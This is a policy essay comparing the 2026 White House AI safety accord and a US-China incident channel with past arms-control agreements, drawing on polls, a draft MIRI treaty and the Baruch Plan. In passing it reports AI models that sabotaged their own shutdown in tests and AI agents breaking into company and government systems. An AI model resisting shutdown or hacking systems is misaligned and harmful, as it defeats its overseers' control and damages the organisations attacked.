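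Two official responses followed within weeks. Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel on 25 September, and four days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The one-page accord is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, stop them from hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The accord is not a law, and it sets up neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Trump called it "morally binding", Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super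 Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord includes a version of the outside evaluators Amodei proposed, and the incident channel is a small piece of international cooperation. Neither covers his proposal on the pace of development, the only one that would have limited development itself.

Meyer's account of protest, in which moderates accept a limited concession and return to ordinary politics, fits this sequence quite well. Amodei signed the accord 17 days after his essay appeared. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). On the day of the signing, Vice President J.D. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence'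 executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Zuckerberg and Vance may have said these things to head off a law, or because they thought the accord would work.

The order of events proves little by itself. The channel came out of talks that Trump and Xi agreed on in May, before the July letter. In June, Trump had already ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move away from growing calls for regulation, but the June order suggests the administration had preferred voluntary measures all along.

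The accord could also be a stepping stone. According to the text printed in The Western Journal, its signatories accept that it might one day make sense for governments to write the commitments into law. That is weaker than the promise in the preamble of the 1963 test ban, but there is a recent precedent for moving from voluntary to binding rules. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, Eoin McNamara (2024) recounts that Joe Biden's administration also began with voluntary guidelines. Experts publicly doubted them, and in October 2023 the administration introduced what he calls the first legally binding American safety rules for AI. The critics deserve some of the credit for those rules, just as the campaigners who denounced the 1996 landmine protocol deserve some for the ban that followed. But Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January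 2025.

### Whether the pressure has fallen

If the agreements calmed the public, worry about AI should have fallen after the end of September. The polls cannot show whether it did, because they were taken before then. A mid-September CBS poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC interviewed people from 24 to 28 September, so the incident channel was announced during their fieldwork and the accord the day after it ended. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of those interviewed thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow.

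A third poll, by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, came out in October, after the accord. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% of respondents said AI was bad for society, 73% saw a high risk that it would hack secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. These answers suggest that the public was not reassured. But the three polls asked different questions, so a change between them could come from the wording.

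None of the three shows how much people care. Graham's surveys on nuclear testing showed that people may express interest in a subject when an interviewer raises it but hardly ever name it unprompted. About 80% of respondents to the Associated Press poll called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, but the question invites that answer.

Congress is a better place to look, because a safety valve would show up there as stalled bills. Members of both parties have proposed rules for AI. In October none of their bills was likely to advance soon, but that was because Congress had gone into recess before the midterm elections (Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The parties also had little to gain from the subject, since 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.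 Data centres became an issue in several major races, and the Republicans lost ground in November, but voters had many other reasons to turn against them.

The evidence should improve in 2027. A new Congress meets in January, and a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days, until the beginning of February, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If officials or companies then cite the accord as a reason to vote against a bill, that will be much stronger evidence for the safety-valve view than the dates are. If Congress writes the four commitments into law, the accord will have been a stepping stone.

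### Why a half measure might be dangerous in itself

Some critics distrust partial limits for reasons unrelated to public opinion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity if anyone built it with present methods. Its governance team drafted a treaty to prevent this, published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that several existing models exceed. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.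 The draft also includes the "extraordinary events" withdrawal clause from 1963, but a state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

The treaty would restrict research as well as computing power. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. If governments capped only computation, a model trained at the cap three years later would be as capable as one that takes 27 times as much computation today. SALT I left a similar gap by not limiting warheads. Competition moved into warheads after that treaty, whereas AI algorithms are already improving quickly.

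In a post on the forum LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team also warns that if only some countries join, the careful developers slow down while the reckless ones keep racing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cautious developer's superintelligence would end in disaster 10% of the time and a reckless developer's 40% of the time, and that only the first to finish matters. If the cautious developer has a 70% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 19%. If it then slows down alone, halving its own risk but cutting its chance of finishing first to 30%, the overall risk rises to about 30%. If a shorter delay still halves its own risk but leaves it a 65% chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to about 17%. A one-sided slowdown is therefore dangerous mainly when it uses up the cautious side's lead.

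The team thinks no developer is on track to make superintelligence safe, which weakens this argument. If the cautious developer would fail almost as often as the reckless one, it matters much less who finishes first. The main problem with a partial halt is then that it gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone, and that the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years by pausing together without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

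Neither worry applies to the September agreements, which slow nobody down. MIRI's team recommends AI hotlines between Washington and Beijing among the measures governments could take now. It also sketches a staged path that runs from joint declarations and chip tracking, through secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, to negotiations on the ban. Scher and colleagues call this path hypothetical, but they defend the general approach on the grounds that arms control has historically developed this way. Their argument against half measures concerns limits that bind only some developers, and they see small communication measures as stepping stones.

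The team doesn't think every country has to join at the start either. It calls partial adoption "not a deal-breaker" because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control the supply of advanced chips. A coalition that included those countries and China could keep the chips from everyone else. The 1963 test ban gave its members no such power over France and China, which tested anyway.

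### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Anyone who wants to begin with the full agreement has to explain why governments would accept it this time. In 1946 the United States proposed to put nuclear technology under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the attempt. A group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had designed a United Nations authority that would own all the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Harry Truman chose to present the plan, made it harsher. His version added swift punishment for violators, removed the Security Council veto on nuclear matters, and would have started with a survey of Soviet resources that the United States did not have to match.

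The Soviet Union answered the Baruch Plan with a proposal to ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, before any system of control was in place. Only the United States had any to destroy. In December 1946 ten governments voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

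Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials valued their monopoly. Moscow would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to its survival. The stages were also unfair. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the state of its research and the size of its uranium reserves, and that the plan made it reveal both before the Americans gave up anything. MIRI's stages could have the same problem if they began with declarations of where data centres are, because the side with more to hide would give up more at the start.

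The failure of the Baruch Plan supports partial agreements in one respect, because it was the most ambitious plan and the first treaty to restrict nuclear testing came 17 years later. ControlAI, which campaigns for international limits on AI, draws a similar contrast in *Cold War to Code War*, presenting the Baruch Plan as a failure and SALT as having "paved the way" for deeper reductions. But the contrast is partly unfair, because by the time of SALT the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces and could verify the agreement by satellite.

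The Baruch Plan is also relevant to the safety-valve view. Support for international control was strong in early 1946 and had largely disappeared by the end of the year, although no partial agreement had given the public a reason to relax. Because pressure can fade without such an agreement, a fall in concern about AI during 2027 would not show that the accord had caused it.

Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement for people who want a deep agreement on AI. Ten months after Hiroshima, a proposal that would normally have seemed naive was official American policy. They think this can happen when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. But they warn that 1946 is a single case, so its outcome is weaker evidence than the reasoning of the people involved.

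### The case for no limits

The stepping-stone and safety-valve views both assume that a deeper agreement would be good, but Trump rejects that assumption. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that called for care. He added that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

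Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest argument for this position in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by an American institute that favours strong nuclear forces. They think arms control works by counting and capping things, which cannot be done with AI. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find no difference in the model. They expect China to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They also argue that China gains from any slowdown because it is behind. They want the United States to deny its rivals chips, software and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

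Part of this argument undermines the rest. Dodge and Hochberg want to rely on the concentration of chip-making in a few friendly countries, and MIRI's team relies on the same concentration to enforce its treaty. If those countries can keep chips from China, they could in principle help to count them under an agreement. Smuggling that made counting hopeless would also weaken export controls. The article cites criminal charges in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. Its stronger point is that a government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power has a strong reason to cheat on a limit. The article also describes AI models that sabotaged their own shutdown in tests, and developing AI faster would not reduce that danger.

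Someone who thinks limits on AI would be a mistake should welcome a small agreement that acts as a safety valve by reducing demand for those limits. The risk, on this view, is that small agreements turn into large ones. Dodge and Hochberg accordingly call international frameworks for AI "a diversion at best". Trump's government has nevertheless signed several small agreements, perhaps because it expects no larger ones to follow.

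His opposition also affects the argument about 1963. A partial agreement may do little harm if the deeper one had almost no chance, and a binding treaty on AI development has almost no chance while Trump is in office. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. The incident channel has therefore probably displaced nothing. An American law on AI safety had a better chance, given the polls and the bills in Congress, so the charge of relieving pressure is more serious against the White House accord.

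### The pace of AI and the pace of treaties

Critics complained that nuclear treaties came too slowly, and AI is changing much faster than missiles did. A common measure of AI progress is the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, which uses a stricter success rate of 80%, and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that such horizons double about every four months. The table shows how much they would grow over the intervals between earlier partial agreements and the next ones if that rate continued.

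| From | To | Months | Doublings | Growth in task horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine protocol | Landmine ban | 19 | 4.75 | 27 times |
| Vienna Convention | Montreal Protocol | 30 | 7.5 | 180 times |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 59 | 14.75 | 28,000 times |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | SALT I | 106 | 26.5 | 95 million times |

The lower rows are not forecasts, because no trend of this kind continues indefinitely, and a longer task horizon is not the same as greater danger. But even the quickest of these successors would have arrived after a very large change in AI capabilities. Limits that seemed adequate when talks began would probably be out of date by the time negotiators signed. On 19 November, eight weeks (half a doubling period) after the Washington summit, the scope and operation of the incident channel were still unclear, according to The Straits Times'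 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The rapid development of AI strengthens the safety-valve view, because any delay that a partial agreement causes does more harm. But it is not a reason to refuse partial agreements, since holding out for a full treaty also takes time, and the Baruch Plan's supporters got neither kind of agreement. Faster methods may suit AI better than treaties. Eoin McNamara suggests that the great powers apply Osgood's method of reciprocated gestures to AI safety, and Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged such gestures within days of each other in 1963.

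### Incidents in place of fallout

AI has no close equivalent of fallout, a harm that parents could picture and that the 1963 treaty largely ended. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the danger of nuclear weapons was easy to understand after Hiroshima, whereas the risk of AI accidents is subtle and depends on theory. The September agreements also did not end a harm. AI agents have broken into the systems of companies, research institutions and government agencies in recent months, and neither the accord nor the channel by itself prevents further break-ins.

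Visible harm favours the stepping-stone view, because people who are still being harmed, or who read about a new incident every few weeks, have less reason to think the problem solved. The same was true after the landmine protocol and the Vienna Convention. But the accord commits companies to stop their models from hacking. If it succeeds, break-ins would stop making news while the models kept becoming more capable, and the public might lose interest, as Stone thought it did when strontium-90 disappeared from the milk. An accord that prevents the visible incidents is therefore more likely to act as a safety valve than one that fails.

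### Private builders

The governments that agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open owned those weapons, whereas companies build the most advanced AI. Eoin McNamara points out that Washington has less control over these companies than it had over nuclear scientists on government programmes. A president who promises limits on AI has to impose them on businesses that lobby Congress. Companies can also abandon a voluntary accord without the three months' notice that the test ban requires.

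On balance, this favours the safety-valve view. A voluntary promise gives companies a way to avoid a law and gives officials an excuse not to write one. Weapons laboratories also defended their work after 1963, but they depended on the government for their budgets, while AI companies raise money from investors who expect growth. However, a company that pays for audits has some reason to want its competitors to pay too, and only a law can make them. Commercial rivalry could then turn the accord into regulation, much as it makes trade blocs grow in Baldwin's theory.

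### Verification and parity

Inspectors could check nuclear treaties with physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, though the 1987 missile treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable test shows whether an AI system is dangerous. Researchers are trying to read a model's inner workings, but not all experts would accept the results as proof yet. MIRI's draft starts with large clusters of chips because they are easier to find and inspect. Inspectors would still need to visit the sites, and the two governments have not agreed to that.

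If nobody can verify a deep agreement yet, a small one is not displacing it. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for arms control on AI and recommend confidence-building measures and verification research in the meantime. That supports the stepping-stone view, but only for small agreements that include such research, which the September agreements do not. Because neither side can check whether the other keeps humans in control of military decisions, they would learn little about each other from years of apparent compliance.

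A harder obstacle is that AI has no obvious stopping point. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no visible limit of this kind. Rough parity made SALT I possible, but two governments that expect every improvement in AI to bring a further advantage may never reach a point where both will accept parity. Small agreements between them could go on for years without either being ready to stop building more capable AI.
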